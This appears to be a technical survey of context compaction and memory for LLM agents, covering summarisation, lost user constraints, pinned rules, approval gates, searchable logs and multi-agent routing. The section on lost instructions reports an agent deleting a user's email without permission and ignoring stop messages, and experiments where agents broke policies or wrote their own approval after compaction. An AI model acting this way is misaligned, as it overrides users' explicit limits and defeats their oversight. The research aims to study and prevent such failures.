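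Pan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *SmoothAgent*, hide the delay by preparing the summary early. Their system has a soft threshold below the real one. In their test, it worked like this:

1. At 11,000 tokens, the server starts summarising the older messages in the background while the agent continues working.
2. The server also processes the summary in advance, so that its stored computation is ready to use.
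3. At 15,000 tokens, the system replaces the older messages with the finished summary. Anything that arrived after the summarising began stays in the history word for word.

The server prepares the summary in the background, using only spare capacity so that it doesn't slow down other users' requests. If the summary isn't ready in time, the server gives it higher priority and the agent waits for it.

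Pan and colleagues tested four ways of compacting an agent's history, including summarising it, moving tool outputs to files and keeping only recent turns. Summarising made the first token of the reply after compaction arrive up to 11.9 times sooner, and the average wait fell by about 62% across all four methods. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on a 28-step code-reading task, with summaries of only 128 tokens. The experiments measured speed but not whether the agents' answers changed.

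SmoothAgent needs access to the software that runs the model, so it doesn't work with a commercial API. Anthropic's on-demand service offers a similar option. A program requests the summary, continues the conversation and swaps the summary in when it arrives. A refinement loop could request it while the writer waits for a test suite to finish. The test results would stay in the history word for word, because they arrive after the summarising has begun.

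## User instructions lost in summaries

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on her Mac mini, had started deleting her email without permission. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked in a test inbox for weeks, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

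Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the conversation. One of the agent's commands was to trash every email older than February 15 that wasn't on its keep list. Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt.

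Yue said her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction to wait. The database attributes this explanation to her. Losing that instruction can't explain why the agent ignored her later messages telling it to stop.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of instruction a side constraint. A side constraint is a user's requirement or preference about how a system does a task, and it applies until the user changes or withdraws it or its scope ends. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Sarah and, from now on, to show a draft before sending anything. Emailing Sarah is the task, and showing drafts first is the side constraint.

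A summary can keep the task but omit a constraint, because the agent can continue working without the constraint. For example, an agent sorting an inbox needs to know which emails it has already read to keep going, but not that it must wait before deleting any. Salle and colleagues suggest that this is why the rules in their ProgramBench runs disappeared, even though the summarising prompt asked for lasting constraints.

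### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and an inbox of 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens. The agent had to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not act until told to. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the framework compacted it once, using the Pi summarising prompt that OpenClaw also uses. The agent then received a message such as "Keep going", but no message approved a deletion.

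Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before compaction but deleted some in 30 sessions afterwards. One summary changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. When the researchers restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary included the constraint (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted it (37%).

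The 100 sessions are weaker evidence than 100 independent runs would be, because they continue only 20 original runs, each with five different follow-up messages. The study also had no comparison group that continued with its full history, so some of the increase may have come from the agent being further into the task.

### Retention and compliance

ConPact, the larger test in the same paper, uses 15 side constraints that the researchers wrote themselves. They added each one to 150 long histories, 50 each of tool use, web research and chat. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long, with the constraint in the first user message. After compaction, they measured two things:

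- Retention is the share of cases in which the compacted history still contains the constraint as an instruction, in any wording. GPT-5.4 judged this and agreed with a human on all 50 cases they both checked.
- Compliance is the share of cases in which a model follows the constraint afterwards. Under a rule to use metric units, for example, the model was asked the height of Mount Everest and chose between an answer in metres and one in feet.

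A model that guessed would comply about half the time. The paper therefore also calculates effective retention:

(*c* − *c*₀) / (*c*₁ − *c*₀)

Here *c* is compliance after compaction, *c*₀ is compliance with a full history that never contained the constraint, and *c*₁ is compliance when the constraint comes right after the summary. A result of 1 means compaction did no harm, and 0 means the constraint had no effect. For gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt on tool-use histories, the result is (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 0.28.

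The next table shows retention. GPT-5.4-mini worked on longer histories of 220,000 tokens and had fewer trials.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the five latest turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes single tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
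| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average is 17%, or 23% without the two methods that don't write a summary. It is a poor guide to any particular system, because the results range from 0% to 98%. Pi's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, which is probably why it did better on tool use and research.

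The chat test was unusually hard because each history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first could easily look out of date. The open models' summaries were also very short, averaging roughly 350 to 860 tokens. GPT-5.4-mini was the strongest summariser in the study, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

Keeping the full history didn't solve the problem either. Compliance was only 59% to 71% when the constraint was in a 100,000-token history, compared with 94% to nearly 100% when it came right after a summary. A short summary that includes the constraint may therefore work better than a long history that does.

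The multiple-choice format could have distorted these results, so Wang and colleagues also let the model write freely and call tools under six of the constraints. Compliance was 73% with the full history, 32% after compaction, and almost 100% when the constraint appeared after the summary. In one case, the user had told the model to draft emails but never send them, and it sent one after compaction.

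### Length, position and wording

Summaries of shorter histories kept more constraints. For tool-use histories, summaries kept about 90% of the constraints at 10,000 tokens, and that share fell steadily as the histories grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so longer histories had to be condensed more. Compacting earlier might therefore help, but it also means compacting more often, and the experiment measured only one compaction at a time.

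Constraints in the first message were the most likely to be lost. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, retention on tool-use histories was 36% for a constraint in the first user message, 57% for one in the middle message and 80% for one in the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the summarising instruction, which comes at the end. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised retention to 59% for the first message but only to 81% for the last, which supports their explanation.

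Stronger wording helped somewhat. With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, retention rose from 9% to 22% when the user called the rule an important constraint, to 19% when they said it applied for the rest of the session, and to 24% with both. Repeating the rule in different places also helped, with most of the gain coming from the first ten repetitions.

The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, using the histories of coding agents that had worked on those issues. One user, for example, told the agent to ignore certain runtime errors. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. Some survived only because the agent had repeated them while working.

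Losing these constraints often did no harm. LLMLingua-2 kept under 1% of them, but the model still chose the compliant action 80% of the time, compared with 98% when the constraint came after the shortened history. Many of the constraints were probably things a competent programmer would do anyway.

### Requests that conflict with a lost rule

A missing rule matters most when a later request conflicts with it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with nine policies and seven models. In one example, the policy forbids emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does other work, and then the user asks it to email an outside lawyer.

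No model broke the policy when it was in the full history. After compaction, the models broke policies in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received a policy. The rate after compaction was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1, but each model had only 27 runs.

The best evidence that the missing rule causes the violations comes from edited summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen added the policy back to the same summary. GLM-5.1's good result in the main test therefore depended on its own summaries. When it worked from summaries by DeepSeek's model, it broke policies in 53% of runs.

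The figures only partly support Chen's conclusion that the model writing the summary, not the agent, determines the outcome. Given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek's model broke policies in 93% of runs and Claude did in 33%, so the choice of agent also mattered.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have learned in training to refuse many requests that would break general safety rules, but they can follow a company's spending limit only if it is in the context.

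Shorter summaries and repeated compaction led to more violations. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. In another test, violations reached 78% after four compactions. AutoGen's buffer, which keeps only the latest messages, dropped the policy every time, and DeepSeek's model broke it in all 20 runs.

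These rates are much higher than on ProgramBench, where agents seldom broke a rule that had dropped out of the summary. This is probably because Chen's users ask directly for the forbidden action, so an agent without the rule does as it was told. In ordinary work, the risk depends on how often the task gives the agent a reason to break the rule.

### Restating rules and asking the summariser to keep them

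The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule after compaction. In the inbox experiment, this cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The reminder to wait may have been less effective because the summary presented deletion as the task. The user also has to notice that compaction has happened and remember which rules to repeat.

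A developer can instead tell the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint. Wang and colleagues added this instruction to Anthropic's prompt and tested it on the chat histories. Retention rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but the summaries still lost most constraints on this difficult test.

### Extracting and pinning rules

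A more reliable method is to store the rules separately, so that they don't depend on the summary. Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to collect them as the conversation goes on:

1. After each user message, the small model receives that message, the assistant message before it and the list of rules so far. The assistant message helps it understand a phrase like "do that going forward".
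2. It checks whether the message contains an instruction that would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later.
3. If so, it writes the rule in one sentence and quotes the words it came from. The framework adds the rule to the list unless it is already there.
4. At compaction, the framework puts the whole list after the summary.

The list contained 94% of the constraints in tool use, 95% in research and 90% in chat. Average compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading the user messages from a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds in total, and the method needs no extra training.

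The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as Yue's instruction, and missed about one in eight of them. The procedure also has no step for removing a rule. If the user later approves the deletions, the list still contains the instruction to wait, and the agent has to work out that the newer message overrides it.

Pinning exempts the rules from compaction. In Chen's version, the framework stores the rules in a separate buffer, inserts them word for word after every compaction and checks that the new context still includes them. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. Violations also stayed at zero when Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 others. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the policy was in the ordinary history.

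Pinning works only for rules that the framework can identify and quote. A user who rejects three formal drafts in a row clearly wants something less formal, but may never say so.

Claude Code keeps some instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, this file reloads automatically after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain files load into the message history instead, so compaction summarises them with everything else. Anthropic advises developers to move a rule to the main file if it must survive compaction. Still, Anthropic describes these instructions as "context rather than enforced configuration" and recommends keeping the file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less well.

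### Enforcing approval in code

All the remedies above depend on the model obeying text. In the inbox experiment, nothing else prevented a deletion, because the framework carried out every deletion call immediately. A developer could instead build the approval step into the framework:

1. The agent calls the deletion tool with a list of emails.
2. The framework stores the request without running it and shows the list to the user.
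3. The user approves or rejects it through a button or command that the agent can't operate.
4. The framework deletes only the emails that the user approved.

With this design, a bad summary could still make the agent try to delete emails, but the emails would stay in place until the user approved the deletion. This only works if the agent has no other way to delete them. If it can also run arbitrary commands on the computer, as Yue's agent could, a check on one deletion tool isn't enough.

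Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen measured how well such a check works. It is useful only for rules that a program can test, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients, and a program can't easily enforce an instruction to keep the tone modest. Frequent requests for approval may lead users to approve without reading, so it makes sense to reserve these requests for actions that are hard to undo.

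### A refinement loop with all its rules in the first message

Suppose a user asks an agent for a product announcement for hospital managers. The announcement must be at most 400 words and must not name any customers, and the agent must show it to the user before publishing it. A writer and a critic then exchange drafts and feedback, with no further messages from the user. After the fifth draft, the framework compacts the history into a summary that includes only the intended audience and the critic's request for a concrete example.

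The writer adds one, naming a hospital that uses the product. If the critic works from the same summary, it has no reason to object and may even praise the change. Every later round then starts from a draft that breaks the user's rule.

This loop puts the rules in the worst position that ConPact tested, at the start of a long history with no repetition. The latest draft can make up for some of the loss, but not all of it:

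| Requirement | What the latest draft shows | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Write for hospital managers | The audience, from the content and tone | Keep the first message |
| At most 400 words | The current length, but not the limit | Keep the first message and count words in code |
| Don't name customers | No names, but not that the user forbade them | Keep the first message and search for customer names |
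| Show the user before publishing | Nothing | Block the publishing tool until the user approves |

As with the shared buffer described earlier, the best first step is to keep the user's original message in both agents' input. This needs no extractor and can't misstate a requirement. Sending a 200-token message in 50 calls adds only 10,000 tokens. In Chen's comparison of compaction methods, the method that always kept the oldest turn had no violations.

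Extraction becomes useful when the user adds requirements later, but Wang and colleagues' prompt would need changing for this kind of loop. It excludes instructions that concern only the current task, so it would probably leave out the 400-word limit. For a refinement loop, it would be better to extract any instruction that applies to the next draft. The framework must also distinguish the user's messages from the critic's, or the critic's passing suggestions could be listed as permanent rules.

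The critic can help by checking the draft against each requirement in every round and writing out the results. This repeats the requirements near the end of the history, where a summariser is more likely to keep them. It also makes an omission easier to notice, because a dropped requirement would appear in one round's checklist but not the next.

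## Storing the full record outside the context window

An application can shorten what the model receives without losing information if it keeps the full record elsewhere and gives the model a way to read it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that irreversible decisions about what to discard can cause failures, because it is hard to know which parts of a history later turns will need. Storing the full record is easier than getting the right piece back into the context when the model needs it.

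| What the application stores | When the model gets it back | How retrieval fails |
|---|---|---|
| Session: every message and tool output | When a user or program resumes the conversation | The history is too long, so the framework leaves part of it out again |
| Checkpoint: the state of the work at one moment | When a later attempt goes wrong | Nobody saved the useful moment, or the program returns to the wrong one |
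| Notes: whatever the agent chose to write down | After a context reset, or when the agent opens the file | The notes omit the fact or are out of date |
| Searchable log: every message, as text | When the agent searches it | The agent doesn't know to look, or searches for the wrong words |

### Sessions and checkpoints

A session is the stored record of one conversation or one agent run. *Chat History Storage Patterns in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Microsoft, 2026) distinguishes sessions by who stores them. If the provider stores the session, it also handles compaction, but the developer can't control what it drops. If the application stores the session, the developer controls privacy and compaction and can switch providers easily, but has to supply a database and keep the history within the context window. Agent Framework can save either kind of session to disk and reload it after a restart.

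Sessions stored by the provider can also be linear or forking. In a linear session, each new message is added to the end. In a forking session, the default in OpenAI's Responses API, a new request can continue from any earlier response, so each response serves as a checkpoint.

Forking suits refinement loops. If draft 4 is worse than draft 3, the program can continue from the response that contains draft 3, and the new branch won't include draft 4 or the criticism of it. Like carrying only the best draft forward, this loses the information about why draft 4 failed, so the program should add a line explaining it. Forking restores only the messages. If a coding agent has edited files since draft 3, the program has to restore those separately, for example with Git.

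In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the session is a log that the framework can add to but not rewrite. The log is stored outside the framework, so if the framework crashes, a new copy can load the log and continue from the last event. An agent can also reread part of the log by position, such as the few events before an action. This requires a rough idea of when the events happened. Anthropic gives no figures on how much rereading improves the agent's work.

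### Notes and progress files

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* advises developers to find the smallest set of useful tokens that makes the desired result likely. One way is to keep only file paths, links and saved queries in the context, and have the agent use them to load material when it needs it. This is slower than preparing the material in advance, and an agent without good guidance can fill its context with material that doesn't help.

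An agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. When Claude played *Pokémon*, it kept maps of the places it had explored and running tallies, such as how many levels its Pikachu had gained towards a target of 10. After a context reset, it read the notes and continued training sessions that lasted hours. Anthropic recommends notes for iterative work with clear milestones, and compaction for tasks with a lot of back-and-forth.

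For long software projects, Anthropic had an agent create a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository and a start-up script before the main work began (AI Engineer, 2026). Each entry in the feature list has a flag for whether that feature passes its tests. Anthropic stored the list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format. The flags are more reliable than a written claim that the work is nearly finished, provided the agent sets them only after running the tests.

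The drawback of starting a new agent from such files is that they must contain everything it needs, as Anthropic notes in *Harness design for long-running application development*. Notes can also fill up with irrelevant material. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, limits notes to lasting facts about the user, reusable procedures and the results of tasks. Excluding passing discussion makes sense for an assistant but would be a mistake in a refinement loop, where a passing complaint about draft 3 may be what the agent needs to write draft 4.

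Notes also go out of date. Anthropic is testing a feature called dreaming to update them. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and revises the notes. Developers can choose to approve the changes first.

### MemGPT and the operating-system analogy

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early system for moving material in and out of the context, at a time when the original GPT-4 had a window of only 8,192 tokens. The system borrows the idea of virtual memory, in which an operating system moves data between a computer's small working memory and its large disk so that programs seem to have more memory than they do.

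MemGPT's context holds fixed instructions, a small notepad that the agent can edit, and a queue of recent messages headed by a summary of older ones. A database outside the context holds every message, and a separate archive holds documents and longer notes. The system works like this:

1. When the input reaches about 70% of the window, the framework warns the agent, which can then save important details to the notepad or archive.
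2. When the window is full, the framework removes enough messages to free about half of it and updates the summary to cover them.
3. The removed messages stay in the database. The agent can search for them, and the results come back a page at a time.

GPT-4 correctly answered 32.1% of questions about earlier conversations when it had only a summary of those conversations, and 92.5% when it used MemGPT. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved less, from 38.7% to 66.9%. In document searches, MemGPT often stopped before it had read every page of results, so it could miss a document that was in the archive.

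*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a worse failure, "memory blindness", in which the agent doesn't know a stored fact exists and so never searches for it. MemGPT later became the commercial platform Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

### GrepMem and the plain-text log

Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested a much simpler system, GrepMem, in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*. It keeps one text file and one search tool, named after grep, a standard command that finds lines matching a pattern.

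1. The framework adds every message, tool call, tool output and summary to the end of the file.
2. When the context nears its limit, the agent writes a summary of its findings, possible answers, failed approaches and next steps.
3. The framework starts a new context with the instructions, the task, the summary and a reminder that the full history is searchable.
4. The agent can then search the file. By default, the tool returns the ten oldest matching lines, each with its neighbouring lines and a label for the turn it came from. It can also just count the matches.

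In one example, an agent trying to identify a composer has a summary that names a document but lists the birth year as unverified. The agent searches for the document's number or the words "born in 19" followed by two digits, and finds the line stating that the composer was born in Tbilisi in 1931.

Yang and colleagues compared five methods using Qwen3.5-9B with a window of 32,768 tokens, training the model separately for each method. The tests came from three sources. In ContextBench, the model reads up to 968,000 tokens of records or service logs before it is asked for exact values or counts. In BCP-Multi, it answers three difficult research questions in one session. In AMA-Bench, it answers questions about another agent's work, with the source material either in a searchable file or fed in before the questions. The table shows accuracy after training.

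| Method | Records | Logs | Research | Agent's work, in a file | Agent's work, fed in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history until the window is full | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 38.3% | 26.6% |
| Summaries | 13.9% | 6.6% | 38.1% | 45.5% | 45.2% |
| Masking old tool outputs | 20.7% | 6.6% | 34.8% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| MemGPT-style memory | 99.9% | 50.0% | 39.9% | 46.4% | 45.4% |
| GrepMem | 97.4% | 95.3% | 46.9% | 46.3% | 46.1% |

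GrepMem scored 95% to 97% on the two ContextBench tasks, while the methods that discard information scored at most 21%. MemGPT also keeps everything and did slightly better than GrepMem on records. It did worse on logs, probably because many of the log questions ask how many entries meet a condition, and MemGPT's search tool counts whole messages instead of lines.

On AMA-Bench, all methods that could continue past a full window did about equally well. Many of the benchmark's questions are about causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve. Keeping the full record therefore helps most when a question depends on an exact detail.

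GrepMem's 8.8-point lead over summaries in research is less certain than it looks, because training seems to have made the summary method worse. That method scored 45.2% before training, 42.9% at the second-to-last evaluation and 38.1% at the end. GrepMem's final score is only 1.7 points above the summary method's score before training. On ContextBench, GrepMem had a large lead even before training, scoring 93.9% on records and 75.0% on logs.

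Searching added little to the cost in most tests:

| Tokens processed per session | Summaries | MemGPT-style memory | GrepMem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ContextBench | 2.11 million | 8.60 million | 2.51 million |
| Research | 1.15 million | 1.97 million | 1.22 million |
| Agent's work, in a file | 590,000 | 674,000 | 560,000 |
| Agent's work, fed in | 377,000 | 1.30 million | 869,000 |

The last row is the exception. The agent searched about 19 times per session and used 2.3 times as many tokens as with summaries, for a gain of less than a point.

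These results come from one small model with a small window. They also contrast with the coding tests described earlier, where saving the history to a file didn't help, probably because most of the work was already on disk. In a refinement loop, the log would probably be most useful for recovering the exact wording of old feedback.

Pattern search easily finds an error code or a test name, but it will miss a complaint that a draft is "stiff" if the agent searches for "formal". A complete log also keeps any passwords and personal data in the conversation, so Yang and colleagues recommend access controls and limits on how long to keep it.

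### Training an agent to take notes

GrepMem records everything automatically, whereas an agent that relies on notes has to decide what to write down. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose what to note while answering questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens, with at most 20,000 tokens in its context. The agent can search the book by meaning or by exact words, read any passage, and write a note on its findings, mistakes and next steps.

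The notes support three ways of continuing:

- In compaction, a new context starts with only the task and the saved notes. The agent loses any work it hadn't recorded, although it can still search the book.
- In folding, the context also keeps everything since the latest note, word for word.
- In backtracking, the agent returns to an earlier note if it has little confidence in its answer. With six notes, it resumes after the third, then after the first, and then starts again from nothing.

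Untrained models made poor use of the note tool. GPT-5.5 never used it on a set of 337 questions, and none of 12,000 trial runs by GLM-5.3, a much larger open model, contained notes that met the researchers' rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore took about 6,000 GLM-5.3 runs, most of them successful, had the model insert notes afterwards, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the results. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

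*R* = *λ_F F* + *F*(*Y* + *λ_M M* + *λ_C*[1 − (*Y* − *p*)²])

where

- *F* is 1 if the answer has the right format and doesn't try to game the grader, and 0 otherwise. If it is 0, the whole reward is 0.
- *Y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
- *M* is 1 if the notes follow the rules. The agent must write at least one before each reset, fewer than five in total, and no two that are nearly the same.
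- *p* is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1.
- The *λ* terms set the weight of each part.

The term in square brackets rewards the model for reporting its confidence honestly. At a confidence of 0.9, it equals 0.99 for a correct answer and 0.19 for a wrong one. The rules for notes cover only their timing and variety, so the model learns what to put in them from whether the final answer is correct.

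| System | Accuracy | Cost of the full test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, folding and backtracking | 36.9% | $37 |
| Reinforcement learning only, one context | 55.0% | $15 |
| Reinforcement learning only, folding | 57.5% | $23 |
| Both training stages, folding | 66.3% | $29 |
| MEMENTO: both stages, folding and backtracking | 67.8% | $48 |
| GLM-5.3, folding and backtracking | 69.3% | $448 |
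| GLM-5.3 with the whole book in its context | 74.3% | $1,270 |

The overall gain was 30.9 points, but more than half of it came without carrying any notes into a second context. Reinforcement learning on the questions alone raised accuracy to 55.0%. With folding, imitating the example runs first added another 9 points. Without that imitation stage, the model almost stopped compacting within 20 training steps. Even with the stage, early in training the model restarted its context only about once every seven training runs, so most questions didn't need a second context.

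Backtracking raised the trained model's score by only about a point but accounted for 43% of its tokens. By the end of training, the model gave low confidence to only 30% to 40% of its wrong answers, so it rarely retried the rest. A test suite would give a refinement loop a better signal for when to backtrack.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent has to learn context management together with its task and its framework. GPT-5.5's score of 13.1% is weak evidence for this, because most of its answers were in the wrong format, and correcting for that raises the score to 57.1%. Claude also kept useful notes in *Pokémon* without instructions on how to organise them, so this particular tool and prompt may be part of the problem.

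### A second model that edits the history

Many developers can't train their agent because they use a commercial model. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) leave the agent unchanged and train a separate context manager with only 4 billion parameters. Before each agent step, the manager receives the numbered messages and returns a list of edits. It can rewrite, delete or merge messages, and the framework copies the rest unchanged.

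The manager first learns the format from edits by stronger models. During reinforcement learning, its main reward is the quality of the agent's final answer. It loses points for invalid edits and for letting the context grow too long. It also loses points if the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row, since that suggests the manager removed something the agent needed. In the search tasks, it gains points when the agent's next search finds a relevant document.

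The table shows accuracy on 150 difficult search questions, averaged over three runs, with a manager trained for each agent.

| Agent | Full history | Manager that only summarises | Manager that edits freely | Average context after editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 7,000 tokens |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8% | 32.2% | 36.7% | 5,200 tokens |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.6% | 33.8% | 36.2% | 3,400 tokens |
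| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% | 1,900 tokens |

The managers kept more of the original text for agents that did better with the full history. Yi and colleagues infer that stronger agents can make use of more detail, while weaker ones reason more reliably with less. This inference rests on only four agents, but it would explain why constant summarising hurt GLM and helped the others. Free editing raised GLM's score by only 2.8 points, or about four questions, so the strongest current models may gain little from such a small manager.

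Without training, the manager lowered the average score from 24.2% to 22.0%. A trained manager also outperformed the full history in 23 of 28 pairings with other agents.

The managers often learned, without instruction, to keep a status message directly after the user's task. It listed the requirements, unresolved points, useful evidence, current leads, rejected answers and searches that had found nothing. This was especially useful for Kimi, which spent 42.6% of its tool calls on repeats when it had no manager.

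The method needs an extra model call at every step, and each edit interferes with prompt caching. The agent also has no tool for recovering a deleted message, although it can fetch a document again. A framework could make deleted messages recoverable by logging the originals before it applies the edits. It should also stop the manager from editing the user's messages, because a faulty edit could remove a requirement.

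### A handover file for a refinement loop

A developer can ask for a similar status record directly, without training a manager. Take the earlier example of a product announcement for hospital managers. After six drafts, the handover file might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirements, in the user's words | Write a product announcement for hospital managers. At most 400 words. Don't name any customers. Show it to me before publishing. |
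| Current best draft | drafts/05.md, 372 words. Open complaint: it needs a concrete example. |
| Attempts that failed, and why | Draft 3 opened with technical specifications, and the critic thought managers would stop reading. Draft 6 added an example but named a hospital, which the user had forbidden. |
| Checks still to run on the next draft | Count the words. Search for customer names. Compare the claim about time saved with the product data sheet. Get the user's approval. |
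| Full record | log/session.txt, with every draft and critique labelled by round |

The next call contains this file and the full text of draft 5. The writer can then add an example about an unnamed hospital.

Recording why each draft failed is as important as recording which drafts failed. If the file recorded only that draft 6 had added an example and failed, the writer might avoid examples altogether. With the reason included, the writer can see that the problem was the hospital's name.

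Code should fill in as much of the file as possible. The framework can copy the requirements from the user's message and replace the saved best draft only when a new one passes the checks. It should also clear the check results for every new draft, because draft 7 may have a different word count from draft 5. The model has to write the reasons a draft failed, and it should do so after each round, while the draft and the critique are still in its context.

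The labels make the log easier to search. A writer who wants a good sentence from draft 3 can search for "draft 3" without remembering the sentence's wording. The labels also help users correct mistakes in the file. If the critic was wrong about technical specifications, every later writer will work from that judgement, but a user who doubts it can look up the original critique and correct the entry.

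## Which messages each agent receives

A framework that runs several agents has to select which messages each agent receives, as well as how much of the history to keep. A writer needs the user's rules, the latest draft and the feedback on it, while a fact-checker may need only the draft and its sources. Sending every message to every agent uses more tokens and lets one agent's mistakes influence the others, but an agent that receives too little has to guess the missing information.

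### Four ways to route a history

The table compares four common patterns. In each, four agents make 40 model calls in total, and each call adds 1,000 tokens of history.

| Pattern | Input tokens | What is hidden | Typical failure |
|---|---:|---|---|
| One shared transcript | 820,000 | Nothing in the conversation | Agents copy each other's errors |
| Handoff with the whole history | 820,000 | Later work, from the agents that have finished | The transfer loses a message, or the new agent inherits a mistake |
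| Subagents that return only a result | 230,000 | The subagents' work from the lead agent, and the conversation from the subagents | A vague brief, or results that don't fit together |
| Shared store | 340,000 | Anything an agent doesn't look up | An agent misses an entry or uses an old one |

In the third row, each subagent makes ten calls with its own history, and the lead agent uses another 10,000 tokens to write four short briefs and read four results of 1,500 tokens each. In the fourth row, each agent instead loads 3,000 tokens from the store at the start and keeps them in its context for all ten calls. The figures exclude system prompts.

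AutoGen's group chats use a shared transcript, in which each agent's message goes to all the others. This suits a short discussion, but the agents can make each other's answers worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in areas such as medicine, coding and finance. Many of the errors appeared only after the agents had read each other's answers. Some groups agreed too early, and others talked a member out of a correct minority answer. The study covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often reading the other answers helped.

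In a handoff, one agent passes control to another along with the conversation so far. When OpenAI launched its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, in 2025, handoffs worked this way by default. The new agent doesn't have to ask the user to repeat anything, but the user's message has to be in the history before the model processes the handoff. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a bug report from PraisonAI, an open-source framework that added the message only afterward, so the receiving agent had no task.

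A handoff also usually changes the system prompt, so the new agent can't use the old agent's prompt cache. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, reading a 30,000-token history costs the new agent 15 cents, compared with 0.6 cents from the cache. On current Claude models, changing the system prompt also makes earlier reasoning blocks unusable.

Subagents are the default in Anthropic's Research feature and in Kimi's Agent Swarm, both described below. The lead agent writes a brief for a subagent, which works in a fresh context and returns its findings. The lead agent's history stays short because the subagent's searches and unsuccessful attempts never enter it.

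In MetaGPT, an open-source system that simulates a software company, agents publish documents and messages to a shared pool, and each agent takes the types its role needs. Files can serve the same purpose. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* recommends that subagents save long outputs as files and give the lead agent only a reference. This prevents the content from becoming slightly less accurate each time an agent passes it on.

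### Two rounds with AutoGen's coder and reviewer

The *Reflection* page in Microsoft's AutoGen documentation presents a small refinement loop that doesn't exactly fit any of these patterns. A coder and a reviewer work on a function that sums the even numbers in a list. The page includes the full code and a log of one run with GPT-4o-mini, which took four model calls.

| Call | What the model received | Input tokens | What it wrote |
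|---|---|---:|---|
| Coder, round 1 | Instructions and task | 101 | Its thoughts and a short function |
| Reviewer, round 1 | Instructions, task and code | 163 | A request to check that the input is a list of integers |
| Coder, round 2 | Instructions, task, its first thoughts and code, and the first review | 421 | New thoughts and a function with the check |
| Reviewer, round 2 | Instructions, task, new code and the first review | 420 | Approval |

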